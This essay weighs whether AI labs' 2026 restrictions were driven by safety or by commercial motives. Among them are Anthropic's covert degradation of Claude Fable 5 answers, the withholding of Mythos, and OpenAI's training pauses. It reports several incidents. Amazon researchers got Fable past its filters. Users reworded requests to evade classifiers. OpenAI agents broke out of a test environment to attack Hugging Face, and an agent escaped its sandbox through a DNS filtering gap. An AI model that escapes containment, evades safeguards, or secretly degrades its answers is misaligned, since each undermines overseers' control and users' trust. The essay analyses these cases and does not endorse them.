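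Safety and competitive motives should be easier to tell apart once a model whose reasoning is hidden is no longer unusually dangerous. Suppose anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as good at attacking software. Hiding the older model's reasoning then prevents little harm, but the lab still has a commercial reason to hide it if the older model is better at, say, drafting contracts. Releasing the reasoning would mean giving up that commercial advantage, and a lab that kept it hidden would need a reason other than safety.

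The other policies a lab supports in the name of preventing copies also matter. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's November post backs three US bills, including the Chip Security Act. Controls on chip exports would slow even a Chinese lab that had never copied anything. The danger of copied models without safeguards is therefore not a reason for these controls, though OpenAI may have separate security reasons for wanting them.

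Wider access for researchers would be the most practical test. A lab could let researchers it had not chosen search raw reasoning on its own computers, limit how much they could take away, and let them publish what they found. This would not expose customers to the text or give copiers enough to train on, so it is compatible with both safety arguments. The lab would mainly lose control over bad news. If a safety-motivated lab would accept with probability 0.4 and a competitively motivated one with probability 0.1, acceptance would raise the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 80%. A refusal would lower it only to 40%, since even a sincere lab may worry about leaks or its customers' privacy.

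## Limits on using AI to build AI: does the rule bind the company that makes it?

A lab that wants to catch up with Anthropic can train a model on Claude's answers. It can also ask Claude to help write its training software or design its chips. In June 2026 Anthropic limited this second use in Claude Fable 5, while its own researchers kept using the same underlying model. AT&T had earlier done something similar by requiring a protective box for competitors' switchboards but not for its own.

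### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would handle instead: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to tell users each time this happened. Anthropic left a fourth limit out of the post and described it on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

The fourth limit covered "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models, such as Claude. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (which feed a new model its first and largest body of text), systems that spread training over many computers, and AI chip design. Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse without telling the user.

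Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which lists three methods Anthropic could use. It could change the request before the model read it, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small part of the model to behave differently on these subjects.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By that estimate, the limit was narrow but perhaps severe for the organisations it affected. If they sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened at least 30% of their answers (0.03 / 0.1). AI developers probably send more than that, so the true share was likely lower.

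Anthropic's main reason for the limits was the danger of speeding up less careful developers. In the system card revised on 11 June, Anthropic (2026) also mentions the overall pace of AI development, though it is unsure how severe that risk is. The ban on competing models in its terms of service restrains only customers who intend to comply, whereas a classifier also stops those "most willing to violate these terms".

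A spokesperson later added a national security reason, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

### The reversal

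Researchers found the passage within hours, and by the night of 10 June Anthropic had given up the secrecy. It kept the limit but said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

Anthropic traded visibility for fewer false alarms, according to a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly.

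Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles frontier development, and that rewording can lower a score by 20 points. If users can't tell when the classifier has flagged a request, few will bother to reword, and Anthropic can block everything above 90. If users see a notice, the determined ones will reword until it disappears. Anthropic then has to block everything above 70 to stop the same people, which also blocks the harmless requests that score between 70 and 90.

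In its full statement, reposted by frb1 in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible version would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers. Soon afterwards, Fable switched one user to Opus 4.8 for checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The biology filter was even cruder. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that asking "What is protein?" was enough to trigger it.

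By September, though, Anthropic counted frontier development among the categories with the fewest false alarms. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests in this category. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100,000 probing attempts of 5,000 tokens each would cost $5,000. So a visible limit with few false alarms seems to have been possible within about three months.

### What applies now

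The limit remained in place after the backlash and after Fable 5's suspension under US export controls ended on 1 July, as reported by Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It still covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

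Anthropic has dropped pretraining pipelines from its examples and added "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that makes a chip carry out one kind of calculation efficiently. The addition fits the national-security reason better than a wish to hold back American rivals, since a company with that wish would gain more by blocking kernels for the standard chips those rivals mostly use. But blocking those would also annoy many ordinary customers, and Anthropic does not name the chips it means.

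### What the critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called the secrecy "appalling". He accepted the cybersecurity and biology filters as consistent, even though they frustrated users, but objected to a model being made less intelligent without his knowledge. He also asked why, if Anthropic's leaders thought the danger was so important, the company had no classifier to downgrade AI research openly, as it did for its other concerns. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for the reversal, which addressed that question, but said it did not fully restore his trust.

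Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the episode "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that the limit was too broad, because people who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

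Other critics worried about the effect on safety research. Someone who studies how training makes a model deceptive has to train models, and the code can look much like a competitor's. Under the hidden version of the limit, such a researcher couldn't know whether an experiment had failed because the idea was wrong or because Fable had given bad advice. Testers running benchmarks (standard tests of ability) also couldn't tell which scores the limit had lowered.

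### The best defence

It would be inconsistent for a lab that thinks careless competitors are dangerous to sell them the best available tool for catching up. If Fable shortens a year of a rival's work to nine months, selling it to that rival speeds up the race more than most of the decisions people criticise AI companies for. It would have been odd for Anthropic to publish warnings about the pace of development and then put no limit on using Fable to build AI.

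Customers also lost less than some critics implied. They could still use Opus 4.8 for AI development, as they had the day before, and Fable for nearly everything else. And although Anthropic hid the limit from users at the moment it applied, it did disclose it in the system card. A company that only wanted to sabotage competitors would have done better to write nothing. (It might still have disclosed the limit out of fear that an employee would.)

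None of this explains why Anthropic left the limit out of the launch post, where it listed the subjects the classifiers covered and promised to notify users. A company that only wanted to protect its lead could say the same things about the other models still on offer, so they don't establish the motive, and the details of the limit are better evidence of it.

### How Anthropic treats other dangers

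Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other uses, as it acknowledged in August. Once it had a better classifier, it cut the blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. We would expect this if safety motivated the biology limit, but the limit on AI development was much narrower to begin with, so Anthropic had less to loosen there.

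A bigger difference is that vetted biologists and security specialists can get versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says it plans to consider wider access for these two groups but does not mention AI researchers. AI researchers can report a mistaken block, but no programme exists for a university group whose work the classifier would block correctly.

Danger does not easily explain this gap. No university has the computing power to train a frontier model, so Anthropic could safely admit groups below some limit on computing power, or those that work on making AI safe. A company motivated by competition would also lose little by admitting them, so their exclusion may be simple neglect. But a company worried mainly about safety would probably offer safety researchers an access programme, and the lack of one is modest evidence that safety is not Anthropic's main motive.

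The official definitions differ too. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, categorizes refused requests as "cyber" or "bio" if they could enable harm, and as "frontier_llm" if they could help develop "competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. That wording covers even a very careful competitor but not a reckless developer that doesn't compete with Anthropic. Technical writers may have borrowed the phrase from the commercial terms, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an admission of a competitive motive.

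### What secrecy adds

Anthropic's explanation for the secrecy applies at least as well to weapons. If hidden safeguards are harder to get around, the obvious place to use them is on requests to design a virus, where one success could be catastrophic. Yet Anthropic used visible safeguards for those requests and hidden ones for AI development. It had been running biology classifiers for some time, so it may have had a robust visible classifier ready only for biology. That would explain the difference, but it would also mean that Anthropic hid the AI development safeguards because of haste rather than the size of the risk.

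Secrecy would also have suited a competitive motive, because a rival that receives a refusal can use another model, while one that receives a subtly worse answer may waste weeks on it. But either motive could lead a company to hide a limit and to retreat after such a reaction. If, for example, a competitively motivated lab would hide the limit with probability 0.3 and a safety-motivated lab with probability 0.15, the likelihood ratio is 2. An observer who started at even odds should then put 67% on the competitive reading, a smaller shift than Ball's "massively" implies.

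Secrecy weakened accountability more than it weakened the case for a safety motive. Users can complain about false alarms only if they see them, and their complaints help Anthropic make a classifier more precise. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit later without outsiders noticing.

### The ban on competing products

Contracts that forbid customers to compete are standard among AI companies. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API forbid developing models that compete with the service. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid using Claude to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. Its consumer terms are worded so loosely that they could be read as banning the training of any machine-learning model, however small.

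The contract came first and binds careful customers as well as careless ones, so Anthropic might have wanted the limit on AI development even without a safety reason. But the contract can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI and Google have similar clauses, and those alone didn't lead either company to announce a hidden limit like Fable's. Anthropic must also have differed in some other way, such as fearing the technology more, having a more capable model to protect, or being more willing to enforce its contract.

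Because the safety and commercial reasons overlap, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic would have adopted the limit with no prospect of commercial gain. An exception for competitors that meet a published safety standard would help, because it would keep the safety reason for the limit and give up only the commercial one.

### The company's own use of the model

Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic's system card reports "extensive internal use" of it before release. Based on that use, the company concluded that the model was not close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers.

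Anthropic has a rule about its own use of AI to speed up AI research, but the threshold is far higher than for customers. The rule concerns systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet this threshold, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress that it could attribute to AI. A customer could lose access to Fable by asking for help with one part of a training system.

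Danger might explain Anthropic's double standard, though it could not explain AT&T's. The same discovery may be less dangerous in a lab that tests its models thoroughly and guards them well than in a careless one. The exemption is therefore only as justified as the claim that Anthropic is more careful. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades, that claim is much stronger when Anthropic is compared with xAI or DeepSeek than with OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

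The exemption fits badly with Anthropic's worry about the overall pace of development, because a discovery at Anthropic advances the frontier and competitors then hurry to match it.

Even so, the company's own use is weak evidence about its motive. A competitively motivated lab would almost always keep using its best model, say with probability 0.95. A safety-motivated lab that trusted itself would usually do so too, say with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so an observer who started at even odds would put 58% on the competitive reading. If Anthropic had stopped using the model for AI research, the ratio would have been 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 in favour of safety, and the same observer would have put 86% on the safety reading.

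### Howard's proposal

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, suggested reversing the rule. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else could still use it for that. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote.

Howard's last step does not follow. The leader could still make progress with older models and its own staff, and competitors would eventually overtake it. But his proposal reveals a choice that Anthropic's stated reasons leave unclear. Suppose the leader is at 10 on some scale of ability and its rivals are at 0. Without the leader's newest model, any lab gains 10 points in a year. With it, the leader gains 15 and its rivals, who can use it only as customers, gain 14.

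| Who may use the newest model to build AI | Leader after a year | Rivals after a year | Years the rivals are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Only the leader (Anthropic's rule) | 25 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Everyone except the leader (Howard's rule) | 20 | 14 | 0.4 |
| Nobody | 20 | 10 | 1.0 |

The last column is the gap divided by the rivals' yearly gain. Compared with letting everyone use the model, Anthropic's rule does not slow the frontier, but it nearly doubles the leader's head start. Howard's rule slows the frontier and narrows the gap between competitors, which might make all of them hurry.

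A lab worried only about the pace of the frontier would choose either of the last two rows, while a lab worried only about careless rivals would choose Anthropic's rule or the last row, which lets nobody use the model. Only the last row addresses both worries, and Anthropic could adopt it for its own model without anyone's permission. It would then risk falling behind labs that use their own models freely, so even a sincere company might well refuse, but refusing would mean putting its lead above its concern about pace.

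The usual reply is that a careful leader needs the head start. With a 1.5-year lead, it could stop for a year to work on safety and still be ahead, but with a 0.4-year lead it would have to keep going. A larger lead would also make Anthropic's narrowed promise to delay dangerous models more likely to apply.

The reply works only if the leader eventually stops. A company that holds back its competitors and uses its whole lead to build a stronger model has the same effect as one that never cared about safety. Anthropic could make the argument more credible by saying in advance how large a lead would cause it to pause, and for how long. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November is a partial step towards such a commitment, since it would keep Anthropic's own researchers from using a new model immediately. Unlike Howard's rule, it would bind every lab, so Anthropic would not have to give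 up its lead.

### Earlier cut-offs

In 2025 Anthropic cut off or limited three kinds of customer, and its explanations were not all about safety.

| Date | Who lost access | Reasons Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| June | Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was expected to buy | Selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd; computing power was limited |
| August | OpenAI, except for benchmarks and safety tests | OpenAI's staff had broken the terms of service |
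| September | Companies more than 50% owned from China or another unsupported region | Security risks, military use and copying |

Windsurf had only a few days' notice before it lost most of its direct access to Claude. Its planned sale to OpenAI then collapsed, Cognition bought it, and access returned in July. The restriction depended on Windsurf's ownership, not its conduct, so safety cannot explain it, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise.

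Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's engineers used Claude's coding tools before GPT-5's release. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic kept access open for safety tests, which showed that it can separate safety research from work on a competing product, at least for a customer it knows. Fable's limit on AI development has no similar exception.

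The ban on Chinese-controlled companies is broader. It covers banks and carmakers, which don't compete with Anthropic, as well as AI labs. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, which would apply to a bank too. It estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that wanted only to keep its models from competitors could have banned the AI labs and kept its other customers, so the ban is the best evidence of a security motive among the three. A wish to please the US government would also explain the ban.

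In 2025 Anthropic gave a commercial reason for restricting Windsurf's access to Claude, which makes it somewhat less likely that it invented a safety reason for the limit on Fable a year later. But most people would understand not wanting to sell Claude to a company about to join OpenAI, so Anthropic didn't need an excuse then. It had a much greater need for one when it weakened answers for paying customers.

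### What other labs do

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also treat AI that speeds up AI research as a danger, but their published rules for it differ. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a category for AI self-improvement. When a model can serve as a capable research assistant to every OpenAI researcher, the company must protect it better against theft. At a higher level of capability, OpenAI must stop further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

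These rules restrict the companies that wrote them, while Anthropic's limit on Fable does not restrict Anthropic. They are still far from Howard's proposal, because both labs can keep using their best models for research until they decide that a model has crossed the line. Anthropic's policy on its own research works similarly. Its approach is unusual because it also limits customers.

That additional limit prevents less harm if customers can easily get the same help elsewhere. When Fable 5 came out, Lambert considered it the smartest model available to the public, so a developer who went to another lab would have got a weaker one. As other labs catch up, the limit will do less to slow careless developers and less to protect Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic drops it at that point, safety and competition will explain the decision equally well. Opening Fable to outside safety researchers while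 it is still ahead would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives.

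## Withheld and delayed models: does the company bear a cost?

Anthropic's limit on AI development affects a tiny share of its sales. A company that withholds a whole model from the market, or stops training one, may lose much more. According to costly signaling theory, a real loss is better evidence of motive than anything the company says. OpenAI first withheld a model for safety reasons in 2019, but the early cases cost it very little.

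### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had published a copy of about the same size, built with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing, so withholding the full model would no longer have kept people from using one like it.

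OpenAI sold no products in 2019, so delaying the full release of GPT-2 cost it no revenue. The delay brought publicity, and in July, halfway through the staged release, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. I know of no evidence that OpenAI delayed the release to get these benefits, but the delay itself can't rule that out, because OpenAI gave up no revenue by waiting.

In March 2023, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 but kept the model's construction secret. The GPT-4 Technical Report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as its reasons for leaving out the model's size, training data and training method. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would matter more later.

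The safety reason for withholding GPT-4's details has weakened. By the end of 2024, Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of models about as capable as the original GPT-4, with long papers on how they trained them. After that, GPT-4's details could hardly have helped a criminal or a serious competitor, but OpenAI still hadn't published them when it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. By then, lawsuits over copyrighted training data may have been a better reason for silence than either of the two in the GPT-4 report. Customers pay for a model's answers, so keeping its technical details secret costs a company almost nothing.

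### The evidence that Mythos was dangerous

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Carvão (2026) observed in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* that this departed from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Under what it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

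Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the model's discoveries. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the computer.

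The programs' maintainers have patched all three flaws, which they would have had no reason to do if the flaws were imaginary. The larger claim, that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, depends on Anthropic's own count. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description, a short code that changes if the text is altered. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same description in April. This can't prove that the model found the flaw without help, but a company that was bluffing would risk being caught.

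Some independent observers accepted Anthropic's reason for withholding the model, including Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But proof that the model was dangerous doesn't show that Anthropic withheld it for that reason, because the discoveries that showed the danger were also excellent advertising.

### Four other explanations

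Critics have suggested several commercial reasons for withholding Mythos. These reasons lead to different expectations about who would get the model first and what would happen later.

| Reason for withholding | Who gets the model first | When everyone else gets it | What stays closed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | People who fix widely used software | When safeguards work | Help with cyberattacks |
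| Scarce computing power | Whoever pays most | When running it gets cheaper | Nothing |
| Publicity | Famous companies | When there is something to sell | Nothing in particular |
| Favoured partners | Investors and large customers | After the partners have benefited | Whatever the partners want to keep |
| The coming share sale | Anyone who impresses investors | Before the sale | Anything likely to cause a scandal |

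Computing power was scarce. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay for each use until there was enough capacity to include it again. Developers and businesses that paid by usage could have it immediately. Anthropic thus dealt with scarcity by charging for usage. It chose not to do the same in April, though it could have offered customers the prices it planned to charge its partners, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

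A chip shortage makes withholding a model less costly than it looks, because the same chips can earn money running other models. Suppose that in the nine weeks between the two announcements, the chips running older Claude models brought in $2 billion and would have brought in $2.4 billion running Mythos. If Anthropic had no spare chips, withholding Mythos cost it $400 million rather than the full $2.4 billion.

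Sam Altman favoured the publicity explanation. He called Anthropic's warnings "incredible marketing" and compared them to announcing a bomb and then selling bomb shelters for $100 million. The terms of Glasswing only partly fit this comparison. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. If running the model costs Anthropic 40% of the list price, the free use cost it at most $40 million, which is cheap for such publicity. But from June it charged vetted defenders $10 and $50 for Mythos 5, the same prices it charged the public for Fable 5, so it charged nothing extra for removing the safeguards.

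*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release, says some observers suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. The article still calls it reasonable to sell a guarded model to the public and restrict the full one while security teams do their work.

The list of partners is consistent with both a safety motive and a commercial one. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and all four also make hardware or software that much of the world relies on. Google trains Gemini, one of Claude's main competitors, so Anthropic would probably have left Google out if it mainly wanted to keep its best model from rivals. The restriction mostly disadvantaged companies other than Anthropic's rivals. For example, security firms that compete with two of the partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, had to wait while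 those two used the model.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The offering could have influenced the decision in either direction, because higher revenue would have impressed investors, but a cyberattack carried out with Claude could have ruined the offering.

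### What Anthropic kept closed in June

The June release tells us more about Anthropic's motives than the April decision does. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models like Mythos to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky model first. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public but kept the cybersecurity abilities closed. If Anthropic had been acting only to create scarcity or publicity, it could have opened those too.

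The safeguards were costly to build and annoying to use. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them in the month before launch. The safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but programmers and biologists would have been interrupted more often. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards across a range of dangerous tasks, although a British government team made some progress towards one.

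Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' data from these models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks spread over many requests. Some companies refuse to let a supplier store their data, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A customer who leaves over this will probably go to a competitor, which makes the rule one of the better costly signals in the episode. It is an imperfect signal because distillation attempts are also spread over many requests, and the stored data may help Anthropic catch people who are copying its models.

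I think a purely commercial company might well have done much the same as Anthropic in April, because it would have had too few chips, a great deal of free publicity, and reason to fear a lawsuit if a customer used Mythos against a hospital. It would have been less likely to launch Fable 5 with such broad filters and an unpopular data rule, since both worsened a product already on sale.

OpenAI's conduct also counts against Altman's joke. It runs a programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, and in November it announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for equipping defenders before offensive abilities become widely available, which is nearly the reason Anthropic gave for Glasswing. Either OpenAI came to share the fear, or it found that vetted access was good business. A competitor that believed neither could have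 won customers by selling the same abilities to everybody.

### The suspension that Anthropic did not choose

The US government's letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a script that recorded the end of Willison's access about four and a half hours later.

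Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its filters should have kept it from discussing. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, and that officials thought Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

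Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw. If these results are right, the suspension removed almost no danger. The results are Anthropic's own, but other people can test most of the same models.

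The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of about 18 days. Opus 4.8 cost half as much as Fable 5, so a customer who switched to it and sent the same number of tokens paid Anthropic half as much. Customers lost access to the better model, and some probably lost confidence in building on it.

A company's reaction to a restriction imposed from outside may be evidence of its motives, though the restriction itself is not. According to Bove's account of Politico's reporting, Amodei had already resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If withholding a model were profitable marketing, Anthropic should have welcomed a government order that treated Fable as a threat to national security. Instead, it called the order a misunderstanding and worked to reverse it. This suggests that Anthropic expected to lose money while the model was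 off the market, at least once customers had begun to depend on it.

Critics could fairly object that Anthropic wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous models, then complained as soon as a government used it. Anthropic replied that it wanted a transparent process set out in law, and that this was not one. A sincere company could take that position if it believed its test results, but so could a company that supports regulation only when it affects others.

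Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, one of the main things people pay Anthropic for. Anthropic most likely added it to get the controls lifted. Competition doesn't explain the filter, and neither does Anthropic's own view of the danger, since it thought the technique revealed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. An outsider who noticed the extra refusals in July but didn't know about the letter could easily have attributed them to safety or competition.

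OpenAI's restrictions can mislead in the same way. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so the limited release isn't evidence that the company itself is cautious.

The suspension also made warnings riskier for the companies that issue them. Before June, a company that called its own model dangerous mainly risked ridicule. Suppose such a warning now brings in $50 million through publicity but carries a 10% chance of a suspension costing $1 billion. The expected loss from suspension is $100 million, so a company that cared only about profit would keep quiet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the company's new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own rules. That warning is better evidence of sincerity than it would have been in April.

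### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models on research tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed the work to resume task by task. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, while smaller runs and work on products for customers continued.

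OpenAI attributed the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical. Its rules committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, but the dates make it doubtful that this commitment prompted the pause. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, they began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI decided, on 7 August, that Astra might be Critical. The attack was probably the main cause, although OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it.

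Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pause cost. The company mentions "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. The experts Forlini consulted put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million, but that estimate doesn't cover the pause. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, a cost that will continue long after the pause.

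A made-up example gives an idea of the scale. If OpenAI spends $10 billion a year on research computing and the pause left a fifth of it idle, two weeks would waste

$10 billion × 0.2 × 14 / 365 = $77 million

OpenAI would have moved some of those chips to other work, so the waste would have been smaller. A delayed release could cost more. If a new model adds $5 billion a year in revenue, releasing it two weeks late loses about $190 million. But if safety tests or engineering would have held up the model anyway, the pause didn't delay its release.

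Competitors lost nothing from OpenAI's pause and may have gained two weeks, so the pause is hard to explain as an attack on them. OpenAI's motive may still have been commercial rather than concern for the public. A chemical plant that has just poisoned a river, for example, will usually stop production for a while because it expects lawsuits and inspectors.

OpenAI may also have wanted to keep its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several recent departures, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom, who thought more researchers would have left without a pause. Freedman still called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. The two motives are compatible, because if researchers leave careless employers, even a company that only wants to keep them has to be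 somewhat careful.

Anthropic, which has the most valuable reputation for caution to protect, said in the same week that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If such pauses were mainly useful as publicity, it would be strange for Anthropic to leave this one to OpenAI. However, Anthropic also avoided the cost of pausing, which could explain its decision.

### OpenAI's pause in September

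On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work with a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot on the real internet. It used a gap in OpenAI's filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

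OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause may have been shorter, since OpenAI decided on it after stopping the first run and didn't announce it until 25 September.

This pause was shorter than the one in August but broader, and the event that caused it was much less serious. An agent had reached a chatbot, and IANS mentions no damage. OpenAI explained that its safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that proved false, the argument no longer covered any similar run. A company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits could have fixed the gap and carried on, so I think the breadth of the pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI took its safety case seriously.

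The timing weakens this evidence somewhat. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Politicians and experts were pressing the labs to slow down, and a pause was an obvious way to answer them. But President Trump had made clear that he would not force anyone to slow down, so OpenAI probably didn't need to stop everything to satisfy the White House.

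### Do the limits shrink when safeguards improve?

The clearest case is the narrowing of Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for what the classifier blocks, asked experts inside and outside the company to review them, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic said the alternative to releasing Fable 5 in June with the broader filters would have been to hold it back for weeks or months longer.

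Anthropic has also widened access to the cybersecurity abilities, as it had promised in April and June. In October, it replaced its arrangements for security professionals with three levels of access that they can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

This kind of loosening is only modest evidence of a safety motive, because it is also profitable. People who ask about their blood tests are customers, and a profit-seeking company would stop turning them away as soon as it could. The requests that remain blocked are more informative. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. Drug companies would pay well for that help, and most of them don't compete with AI labs.

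However, Anthropic has some interest in drugs itself. At the June launch, it reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 proteins they targeted had produced strong drug candidates, which it was investigating. Its scientists had a tool that nearly all outside biologists lacked. Anthropic now runs its access scheme for vetted biologists as the Life Sciences Verification Program. If the program admits companies working on the same diseases as Anthropic, the remaining block will be much easier to attribute to safety.

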